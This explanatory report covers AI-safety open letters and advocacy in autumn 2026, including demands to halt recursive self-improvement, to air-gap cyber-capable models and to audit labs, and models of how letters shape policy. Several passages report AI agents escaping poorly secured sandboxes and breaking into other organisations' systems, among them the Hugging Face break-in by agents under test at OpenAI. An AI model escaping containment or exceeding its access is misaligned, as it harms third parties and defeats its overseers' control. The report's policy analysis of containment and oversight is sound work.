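The Red Lines campaign is the clearest attempt to move from recognising AI risks to discussing specific prohibitions. Its organisers say they held six workshops in five countries within six months, and that the same six kinds of risk, from loss of control to children's safety, came up independently at each one. "Independently" is probably too strong, since the same organisers convened the workshops and had been publicising a list of examples. Still, they used a vague text to bring diplomats and researchers together to discuss particular prohibitions, which is what defenders of vague texts say should happen next.

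FLI's Statement on Superintelligence is the best evidence for the sceptics' alternative. Its signatories asked for something that would bind the companies, and anyone can see whether governments have done it. As a result, the people running the companies did not sign. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is weaker evidence for either side, because its coalition did not depend on those people and hoped to put pressure on them from outside.

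Recognition does seem to have come first for the companies, but it came slowly. Amodei took more than three years to go from signing a warning that requested nothing to signing a request for tools that do not yet exist. Organisers who believe the danger is only months away cannot plan on another three years for the next step.

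## What did advocacy groups demand in autumn 2026, when they thought the danger was near?

Between mid-September and mid-November 2026, advocacy groups and experts issued at least seven letters and statements about AI. In most of these, they argued from past accidents, above all the Hugging Face break-in, and asked for measures that a government or company could begin at once. They rarely said how much time they thought was left.

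### The letter to the Senate

On 16 September, while the US Senate was drafting a framework for AI law, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to its party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories included FLI, Encode AI and the political arm of CAIS, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which work mostly on other subjects. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo were among the individuals who signed.

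The signatories wrote that the summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, together with accounts from several whistleblowers, whom they did not name, warranted a strong response. A week earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon mostly criticised the two companies rather than disclosing hidden facts, so the signatories may have had other people in mind.

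Advocacy groups' main request was for the government, not the companies, to set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted mandatory independent audits of models and of how companies develop them. They asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws than the federal one.

The signatories wanted these examinations to cover models that companies use only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at OpenAI, so a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to them. The request about states concerned Congress's power to override state laws on the same subject. Because of that power, a weak federal law could leave companies with fewer obligations than they had before it passed. One of the individual signatories, the New York legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored his state's law on frontier AI.

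These requests suit a danger a few years away better than one a few months away. Even if the Senate had agreed at once, an agency would still have had to write the standards and hire people to enforce them. The signatories called the risks "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" but set no deadline. Bourgon's organisation wants a worldwide moratorium, but the letter he signed did not mention one. In return, he got allies with millions of members between them and a request that its recipients could meet by changing some clauses in a bill they were already writing.

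### Outside inspectors

The signatories of the Senate letter also complained that voluntary transparency went "only as far as tech companies will allow". That month Dario Amodei and Sam Altman proposed letting outside inspectors work on site at Anthropic and OpenAI. A separate expert letter, "Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators", covered the terms of such arrangements.

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn shows how much depends on an audit's terms, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and did so heavily. A law requiring Anthropic to admit auditors would not have prevented the redactions unless it also specified what auditors may publish or which officials may read the full version.

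### FLI's demands in the week of the UN General Assembly

World leaders discussed AI at length when the UN General Assembly opened in the week of 21 September, and on the 24th FLI's president responded. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said that the urgency required "practical solutions". He demanded that every country immediately introduce and enforce four measures:

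- licences that oblige AI companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that a system is controllable and safe;
- liability for the companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement";
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

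Two days earlier, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre's demands did not depend on one, because each country could pass its own laws. For most countries, the power to exclude companies matters most. Norway cannot license a training run in California, but it can forbid the sale of the resulting model to Norwegians. Developers would hardly notice losing one small market, but they might if twenty were closed to them. Even then, they could keep using unreleased models to build more capable ones, because exclusion affects only what they sell.

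Licensing would probably be the most drastic of the four measures. FLI has argued since 2023 that developers cannot reliably control their most powerful systems. If that is right, no company could honestly give the guarantee that Aguirre wanted, and a strict authority would refuse every application for such a system. That would be close to the ban on superintelligence that FLI called for in October 2025. Liability is weaker because courts apply it after the harm. It gives executives a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it cannot deter anyone from risking a catastrophe so large that no courts would remain to hold them liable.

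Also on 24 September, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society issued at the UN a civil society statement on RSI. CeSIA and The Future Society had kept that subject out of the text of their Red Lines call a year earlier.

FLI made another statement on 28 September, after a group of heads of state published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), called the proposals for on-site inspectors and an international institution "excellent first steps". But he insisted that governments must not give the companies a liability shield against legal claims for harm their products do. He also endorsed an appeal by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. He said countries should press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, "until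 the research to make it safe has been done".

Brakel also asked for investment in hardware verification, technology for checking how advanced chips are being used. He wanted it to be ready for a future agreement that includes both China and the United States. This was an improvement on FLI's 2023 request for a verifiable pause, which nobody then had the means to verify.

Aguirre demanded a halt to RSI, and four days later Brakel asked for limits on it, but neither defined the term. If it means fully automated AI research, a halt would not yet affect the companies' work, because none of them has shown that it can do such research. A halt to RSI in Amodei's broader sense would disrupt much of their daily work. At Anthropic, for example, Claude accounted for more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.

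A regulator would have to draw a line somewhere between these two meanings. It could require a person to approve each experiment, for example, or cap the computing power that AI agents may use for research. FLI did not propose a line in either statement, and without one a company could claim to comply while changing very little.

### Cutting models off from outside networks

In October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made a more concrete request in a letter about "cyber-capable" models, the news agency dpa-AFX reported. These models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The experts asked every organisation that develops, deploys or tests them to adopt strong containment immediately and initially to air-gap them by default, which means isolating the computers that run them from the internet and every other outside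 network.

The experts pointed out that several organisations had disclosed that their models had escaped from poorly secured sandboxes, the closed environments used to run untrusted software, and had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents did this in July, and Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported similar incidents. The experts expected more of these, with far greater damage to critical infrastructure, unless developers changed their practices.

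A sandbox usually relies on software to keep an agent in, and an agent that is good at finding flaws in software may find one in the sandbox. A physical air gap removes the network connection, so the agent can get out only if somebody carries data across or has left a cable plugged in by mistake.

Air-gapping would limit AI products, because a coding assistant often has to download software and a research assistant has to read websites. The experts allowed for this by making the air gap a starting point. They wanted an international body, set up in consultation with governments, to develop standards for connecting models to the internet more safely. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, and the reports would eventually become public.

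Paul Berg's committee made a similar request of biologists in 1974, but its members worked in the laboratories that had to stop. Hinton, Bengio and Russell do not run the leading companies' test systems, so they depended on others to act.

An air gap also does little to prevent RSI, because a company could keep a model off the internet and still have it write code for its successor on an internal network. The narrow request probably helped attract signatures, since people who think superintelligence is a fantasy can still agree that a program able to break into a power company should not be online during a test.

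### How the demands differed from those of 2023

FLI had already asked for early versions of most of these measures in its pause letter.

| Kind of demand | FLI's pause letter, March 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | New regulators and liability rules, to develop alongside the pause | Government-set standards in the Senate's framework; licences; criminal liability for executives |
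| Limits on development | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | A halt to RSI, or limits on it until research makes it safe |
| Operational safeguards | Shared protocols, which developers and experts would write during the pause | Air-gapping of cyber-capable models by default, starting immediately |
| Outside inspection | Outside experts to audit the protocols | Compulsory independent audits of models and of their development |
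| Accusation of one company | None | Anthropic, in November |

In 2023 FLI wanted companies to stop first and work out the rules during the pause. In these texts the groups asked for rules immediately and a halt only to particular activities. They also appealed mainly to governments, as Aguirre had recommended in 2024 after the companies ignored the pause letter. The 463 experts appealed to companies instead, because a company can disconnect a test system without waiting for a law.

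The newer limits address the groups' fears more directly, but outsiders would find them harder to check. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether people or AI agents plan the experiments inside it. Hardware verification might show how many chips are running agents, but it would be much harder to determine what the agents are working on.

Some groups still wanted a much broader halt. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, proposed that the United States and China establish international supervision of the most advanced chips, so that no company or country could go ahead alone. He compared the race to a bus heading for a cliff and said it should brake before anyone argues about the exact probability of a fall, according to *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. ControlAI was promoting British legislation to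 prohibit superintelligent AI, along with a "kill-switch" amendment.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

In November some of the groups began to target companies by name. On the 12th, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Irreplaceable and the Heat Initiative sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups called the companies' behaviour "blatantly illegal" and quoted leading figures from all five acknowledging severe dangers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Public Citizen and the Alliance had signed the Senate letter two months earlier.

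On 18 November, thirteen days after METR's report and one day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which targets Anthropic alone. The statement contrasts the company's warnings about RSI with its race to achieve it first. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges readers to oppose the company's "reckless attempt to amass power", which the statement says Anthropic justifies as serving everyone.

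The statement did not say what anyone should do. Exame noted that it made no concrete request to investors, although CAIS had timed it for the share sale. The statement also gave no date for the danger, so it was hardly an emergency statement, even though it came soon after the report that had alarmed many of its signatories.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) went further in its own announcement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The announcement quoted a different version of the last sentence, possibly from an earlier draft, in which the signatories would "curb Anthropic's political influence". It also included Aguirre's view that Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and push for a law requiring its competitors to do the same. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, asked people considering buying shares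 whether the return was worth risking their families' lives.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first said in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had joined a coalition in signing the statement. It later wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement.

### How well the charges hold up

CAIS made three charges against Anthropic, about RSI, the company's safety policy and its lobbying, as summarised in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

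The charge about RSI has the best support. In September Amodei wrote that RSI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and wrote that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. CAIS added that Anthropic had advanced RSI more aggressively than any other company. OpenAI's figures, published the same day as the statement, are consistent with CAIS's claim, since they show a much smaller acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. But the two companies measured different things, and OpenAI is also trying to automate its research.

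However, Anthropic warned investors in the same filing that it could give no assurance that its safeguards would be adequate, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. The signatories could answer that this makes matters worse, because the company knew the risk and went ahead anyway.

Anthropic did weaken its safety policy, as the second charge says, but not quietly. The 2023 policy committed the company to pause even if its rivals carried on. In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version without that commitment. According to Exame, the company now promises to consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. It also promises public risk reports every three to six months and safety efforts at least equal to its competitors'. Its chief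 science officer, Jared Kaplan, discussed the change with *Time* and denied that it was a U-turn.

Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. CAIS said that the company had resisted SB 1047 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the AEGIS Act, and had privately argued for federal rules that would override state ones. If so, it was opposing what twenty organisations had asked the Senate for in September. FLI claimed that Anthropic refused to back SB 1047 until legislators removed key provisions. Exame, in a fuller account, reported that the company proposed changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but never formally supported the bill. In 2025 it publicly supported SB 53, a California law that makes companies disclose their safety practices.

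According to CAIS, Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans. That explanation fits these cases, but so does the more charitable view that the company thought some bills were better than others. At least one of its positions has caused it trouble. The National pointed out that Anthropic was still in a legal battle with the White House, which had demanded that it remove some restrictions on the Defence Department's use of its models.

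### An alliance of people who want faster and slower AI

At least 80 people had signed at launch, according to The National, and CAIS later counted more than 1,000. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Other signatories were leaders of FLI, MIRI, PauseAI, ControlAI and CeSIA, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

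They could agree on this text partly because its phrases have more than one meaning. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, reported that Verdon worries about Anthropic locking other developers into safety requirements. He uses "self-serving regulation" to mean too much regulation, while CAIS uses it to mean regulation that a company has weakened. If Anthropic stopped lobbying for safety rules, as Verdon wants, CAIS would have more reason to complain.

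Émile Torres, a prominent critic of Verdon's movement, signed alongside him. Gary Marcus, who doubts that systems like today's can become superintelligent, also signed and said his concerns were not limited to Anthropic. Dellinger thought that many of the signatories were sincere but that some of the names needed a caveat. Verdon had also blamed Anthropic, without public evidence, for Jensen Huang's temporary departure from Nvidia. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, but he left in August 2025 to start an investment firm focused on safety research. xAI's owner also rents a data centre to Anthropic, so his old company profits from Anthropic's growth.

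Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile newsletter, accused the safety groups of wanting power themselves. It cited MIRI's proposal to gather AI chips in declared facilities and monitor their use, and an idea from ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, for an international consortium with exclusive control over the most critical research. The accusation is partly fair, since a body able to stop everyone from building superintelligence would be very powerful. But MIRI is asking governments to hold that power under an international agreement, not seeking it for itself. The signatories complained that Anthropic, a private company, would acquire such power by winning a race.

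### Who declined to sign

Nathan Lambert, the founder of Trillium Labs and an advocate of AI models that anyone can download, agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking power and did not acknowledge the risks it created, but he found the statement "too strong for my taste".

Hendrycks also said that numerous AI safety organisations had privately told CAIS that they agreed but could not sign "without risking relationships or future funding". Outsiders cannot check this, and the claim suits him because it lets him treat the missing signatures as evidence for his case. Some of those organisations may have had doubts about the text and given a polite excuse.

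The financial incentive does exist. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and each held more than 20 billion dollars' worth after the share sale. If they keep the pledge and the price holds, that comes to more than 110 billion dollars. Even a small fraction would be an enormous sum for AI safety nonprofits. CAIS's newsletter claimed that Anthropic's leadership was already roughly the field's only funder. That is an exaggeration, since FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, for instance, was Elon Musk's foundation. But an organisation that has never received money from Anthropic's leadership could still worry about losing future donations.

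### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, and the share sale went ahead. It raised more than 81 billion dollars, the largest amount in history, at a valuation of about 1.5 trillion. Before ringing the opening bell at Nasdaq, Amodei said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. In September, after Coxon's resignation, a spokesperson had offered a more specific defence, citing the company's tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

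Neither answer deals with the main complaint, which is about speed. Anthropic's best reply is the reason it gave for changing its policy in February, which was that developers with weaker safeguards could set the pace if it stopped alone. This is a serious argument, and other companies have made it too. But a company that will consider slowing down only when it is ahead has to get ahead first, and its rivals will speed up in response. Aguirre's demand partly avoids this problem, because he wanted Anthropic to campaign for a law that would also bind its competitors. But he wanted Anthropic to stop immediately, before any such law existed.

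The share sale gave critics another reason for doubt. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, appoints four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could combine to neutralise the trust. By then employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, and a delay could reduce their value.

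On 25 November, Amodei came closer to addressing recursive self-improvement, though he was replying to Axios rather than to the statement. Axios had reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should one day surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied holding this view and wrote that nobody should sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of the Axios story. He also said that it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. The Future of Life Institute had been asking for such a limit since September, but Amodei's remark did not commit Anthropic to any action.

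## How could a letter change what governments and companies do?

An open letter does not bind its readers, just as Dario Amodei's remark about limiting self-improving AI did not bind Anthropic. Signatories can only change what other people know, expect of one another and dare to do. They might do this by getting a subject onto the government's agenda, telling people what experts think, giving officials somebody to cite, or showing people who privately agree that others agree too. Each route takes several steps and fails if any step fails.

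### Getting onto the agenda

The best-known account of how governments take up an issue is in a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that he built on an older theory in which organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". In Kingdon's version, three things develop more or less separately. People come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out policies, and politics gives officials reasons to act or to leave the matter alone. Governments are most likely to act when all three come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window, but most windows close before a policy passes.

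For a letter to work this way, people have to be paying attention to a problem, usually because of some event. The organisers have to persuade officials that their own concern explains the event. Officials also need a workable proposal and a motive to choose it, and they must adopt it before attention moves elsewhere. Attention often moves on before anyone can write a policy, so the proposal has to exist beforehand. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) describes the people who succeed as those who frame a problem and have a solution ready.

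"Pacing the Frontier" had some of these advantages. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, which pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, Axios reported. News of the Hugging Face break-in followed in July, so when the letter appeared, officials already had a problem to deal with and some reason to act. But the signatories asked for tools that nobody had invented, so officials had no finished policy to adopt. At best, the signatories were asking the government to prepare for the next opportunity to act.

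The political climate then got worse. In September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The groups that wrote to the Senate that month had a more promising request, by Kingdon's account, because they wanted to change a bill that senators were already drafting.

### Telling people what experts think

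Officials and voters may not know how worried the experts are. A letter can inform them if the signatories know something the readers don't, if they signed because they believe what the letter says, and if the readers hear about the letter and trust it. It changes what governments and companies do only if the readers then act differently because of what they learned.

How much a letter should change a reader's mind depends on why people signed it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI development will soon escape human control. A thousand company employees then sign a warning, and she judges that they would be three times as likely to sign if this were true as if it were false. Her odds should rise to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. But if she thinks the employees would have signed either way, perhaps because their chief executive did, her estimate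 should stay at 20 per cent. A second thousand signatures would add little if those employees had seen the same internal results as the first.

The last step often fails as well, since an official can accept the warning and still reject the request.

A letter can also change what readers believe about politics without changing how dangerous they think AI is. When Daniel Kokotajlo revised his forecasts after "Pacing the Frontier", Mowshowitz presumed that Kokotajlo was partly reacting to learning that such a letter was possible at all.

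### Giving officials somebody to cite

Some officials already want to act on AI but are afraid of looking alarmist or hostile to business. A letter can help them answer critics, because they can point to the signatories. This works only if fear of criticism is what holds the officials back and the critics respect the people who signed.

The most useful signatory therefore depends on the attack an official expects. If opponents say that safety rules would ruin American AI companies, the official would want to cite the head of one. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". A senator could repeat that to a colleague who worries about the industry, but an opponent who suspects the companies of writing their own rules could also use it.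 A conservative senator might get more protection from Steve Bannon's signature on the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition.

Executives can use a letter in the same way. A chief executive who wants to delay a product can tell shareholders that the company's own scientists asked for more caution.

Such cover is weakest against somebody the official depends on. A list of chief scientists is unlikely to protect a Republican from Trump.

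### Finding out that others agree

People may also keep quiet because they don't know how many others share their view. In February 2026 the Pentagon was trying to get Google and OpenAI to accept military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. Employees of the two companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026).

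More than 200 people had signed the letter when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) appeared, and nearly 900 had signed by the time Fortune (2026) reported on it in March. The employees had learned where their counterparts stood, but executives made the decision, and by then they were quarrelling in public, with Amodei calling OpenAI's approach to its own Pentagon deal "safety theater".

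John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave a similar reason for signing "Pacing the Frontier", which he said "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. For a letter to change anything this way, many people must already agree in private but be unsure whether others do. The letter must reach them, and they must know it has reached the others. They must then do something they had held back from doing alone, such as speaking up at work or signing a stronger letter.

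### Why one hesitant person can stop a letter

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining them exceed the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, but he also discussed strikes, where it is risky to be one of only a few strikers. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it, because they are easier to dismiss. Employees considering whether to sign a letter about their own industry are in a similar position.

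Imagine ten employees who will each sign a letter once a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the employee with threshold 1, and their two signatures are enough for the employee with threshold 2. This continues until all ten have signed.

If the second employee is slightly more cautious and needs two names before hers instead of one, only the employee with threshold 0 signs. Everybody else needs at least two names and can see only one.

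| Names on the list | Employees willing to sign, original group | Employees willing to sign, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

The numbers of willing employees include those who have already signed. Signing continues while more people are willing than have signed, and it stops when the two numbers are equal. In Granovetter's notation, r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process ends where F(r) = r. In the changed group, it ends after one person has signed.

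The average threshold rose only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of signatures fell from ten to one. A journalist would probably report that the whole team had protested in the first case and that one eccentric had in the second. Granovetter warned against this kind of inference. The number of signatures does not show how many people agree or how strongly the signatories feel.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe an even starker case, in which everybody in a group has a threshold of one. They are all keen to act, but nobody goes first, so nothing happens. A group with much less interest on average can reach full participation if its thresholds are evenly spread.

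Macy and Evtushenko also found that real groups may be less fragile than those in Granovetter's model, where people never act before their threshold is reached and always act after it. When they let people deviate a little at random in computer simulations, much of the unpredictability disappeared, especially in large groups. In the example above, at the lower of the two levels of randomness they mostly used, each of the two employees with a threshold of 2 would have about a 12 per cent chance of signing at each step with only one name visible. A stalled letter might therefore recover if the organisers could wait, but they may not have time if they hope to use a policy window of a few weeks.

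### Why organisers collect names privately

All ten employees in the changed group could also have signed. If all ten names appeared at once, each employee would see nine others, which is enough for even the most cautious. One signature and ten signatures are therefore both stable outcomes. If employees sign publicly one after another, they stop at one signature because nobody can see that the others would follow.

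An organiser can solve this by privately asking each of ten people whether they would sign if the other nine did. If all ten say yes, the organiser publishes the names together, so nobody has to go first in public. If too few agree, the organiser can drop the letter without exposing those who did.

The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" seem to have done something like this. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) described the list of signatories on the day the letter came out, when it already had about four-fifths of its eventual signatures. Nobody has said whether the early signatories agreed to sign only if others did. Publication also let people at different companies see the same list. Granovetter pointed out that a movement can stall if people see only what their friends are doing, and an engineer at Google may not know anybody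 at OpenAI.

Private collection can still fail. Suppose the employee who needs five others refuses to sign under any circumstances. The employee who needs nine others now has only eight and drops out, which leaves too few for the one who needs eight, and so on. The organiser ends up with five names because of one refusal. Organisers therefore have good reason to spend time on a few undecided people, or to soften a sentence that one of them dislikes.

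Granovetter's example also treats all signatures as equal. An Anthropic employee was probably more willing to sign after seeing Amodei's name than after seeing a stranger's. That makes a long list easier to collect but less informative. Somebody who signs after the chief executive and a thousand colleagues takes little risk, so readers learn less about how worried that person is.

### The same problem among companies

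Companies may also be willing to slow down only if their rivals do. Anthropic stated such a condition publicly in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner" (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). If four companies each need the other three to go first, none will start, even though all four would prefer a slower race.

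Numbers show how much trust a company would need. Take two companies and score each outcome by how good it is for one of them:

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows | 4 | 0 |
| This company races | 3 | 2 |

The company values the outcome at 4 if both it and its rival slow, 3 if it races while the rival slows, 2 if both race and 0 if it slows alone. If p is the probability that the rival slows, then slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better only if p is above two-thirds. With three rivals, any one of whom could spoil the slowdown by racing, the company must think the chance that all three slow is above two-thirds. If it thinks each is 85 per cent likely to slow, independently of the others, that chance is only about 61 per cent, so it races.

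If a letter convinced each company that the others were willing, p might rise above two-thirds, and then no company would have a reason to defect.

The companies may be in a worse position, though. Axios called their situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", where a company does best by racing while its rival slows. If that outcome were worth 5 instead of 3 in the table, racing would be better at every value of p, so reassurance would not help and the companies would need a penalty for racing.

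Nobody outside the companies knows which table is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between companies. The first company to automate its research might gain a lead that nobody could close, which would make racing alone very attractive. But an executive who expects to lose control of the result should not value that lead highly.

### Why a letter cannot hold companies to a slowdown

A signature is also weak evidence of what a company will do. In the table, a company that intends to race gets 3 if its rival slows and only 2 if it doesn't, so it benefits from any letter that persuades the rival to slow and would sign one whatever its own plans were. Employees' signatures may be somewhat more informative, because employees could embarrass their employer if it broke its word, but most of them don't decide when training runs start.

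On 12 September 2026 Amodei publicly called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. None of them could know from these statements whether the others had slowed. According to Felstead, Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause include that several well-resourced developers in more than one country stop on the same terms, and that each can verify that the others have stopped. The developers would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. The on-site evaluators Amodei proposed would have employee-like access, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They could provide part of the verification but could not punish a company they caught racing.

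American competition law makes it harder for companies to supply the missing parts. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn a deal between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for it. Felstead, a lawyer who studies antitrust and AI, thinks a purely voluntary pause under public pressure carries little legal risk because the companies have not agreed to anything. The risk grows as they add commitments, notifications, verification and penalties, since each helps to prove that an agreement exists. But companies would want those features before they trusted each other. Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

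Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would find out only after years of litigation, and might have to pay triple damages.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to Huamani, the plaintiffs claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and they cited "Pacing the Frontier" as an early sign of the agreement. No court had accepted this reading of the letter. If one did, it would give employees a new reason to wait for others to sign first and company lawyers a new reason to stop employees from signing.

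Unlike a letter, a law could require developers to stop at specified levels of capability. Felstead argues that such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. An agency could also inspect the companies and fine those that cheated. Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Altman replied that the talks could begin without an antitrust exemption, Tom's Hardware reported.

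"Pacing the Frontier" sensibly addressed the US government, but an American law alone would not be enough for a company that will slow down only if Chinese developers do too. The state newspaper China Daily objected that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global".

### How to tell whether a letter had an effect

The four routes predict different things, so researchers could look for each of them separately.

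| Route | What we would see if it were at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Officials start work on the letter's specific request soon after it appears, and describe the problem as the signatories did | They were already working on it, or would have started because of some other event |
| Information | Readers raise their estimate of the danger more than similar people who have not read the letter, and then support different policies | Their estimates don't change, or do change without affecting what they support |
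| Political cover | Officials who were already sympathetic begin to act, and cite the signatories when critics attack them | They had committed themselves before the letter, or stay silent after it |
| Common knowledge | People discover that they had underestimated how many others agree, and then speak or act without having changed their own opinion | They already knew how many agreed, or find out and still do nothing |

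Agenda-setting is the hardest to test. Cairney complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's ideas superficially, because the concepts are flexible enough to fit almost any case. Whether a law passes or fails, someone can always explain the result by saying that a policy window had opened or closed. To avoid this, a researcher would have to predict which officials would act, on what request and by when.

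An official may quote a letter in a speech whether it gave them information or political cover, so telling the two apart requires knowing what the official thought beforehand. Private emails showing that a senator had wanted an AI bill for a year and was waiting for respectable allies would be evidence of cover, while information would be the likelier explanation if the senator had dismissed the danger until the letter came out.

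A letter can also look effective when the same event prompted both the letter and the government's response. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed employees and officials in the same week, so the government might have acted even if no employee had written anything. For companies, a convincing sign of a letter's effect would be a company slowing down because its rivals had. Holland & Knight noted that OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in, but OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents and would have had reason to stop even without competitors. It would be stronger evidence if a company with no such accident delayed a planned training run after its rivals showed that they were delaying theirs.

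## What is the evidence that the letters changed policy?

Governments and companies did a lot about AI after the letters of 2023 and 2026, but researchers can trace only a small part of it to a letter. The letters most clearly affected what people said. Politicians quoted the 2023 extinction warning, and legislators and chief executives took up the phrase "pace the frontier". It is much harder to show that a letter produced a law, a summit or a delay in training.

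### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe how policy would have developed without the 2023 pause letter. Researchers can test a vaccination campaign by running it in some towns and not in others, but an open letter is published to everybody at once, so there is no comparison group.

Letters also tend to follow events that would prompt governments to act anyway. If campaigners wrote only after serious AI incidents, and governments acted after 60 per cent of those incidents whether or not anyone wrote to them, action would follow 60 per cent of the letters even though the letters had contributed nothing.

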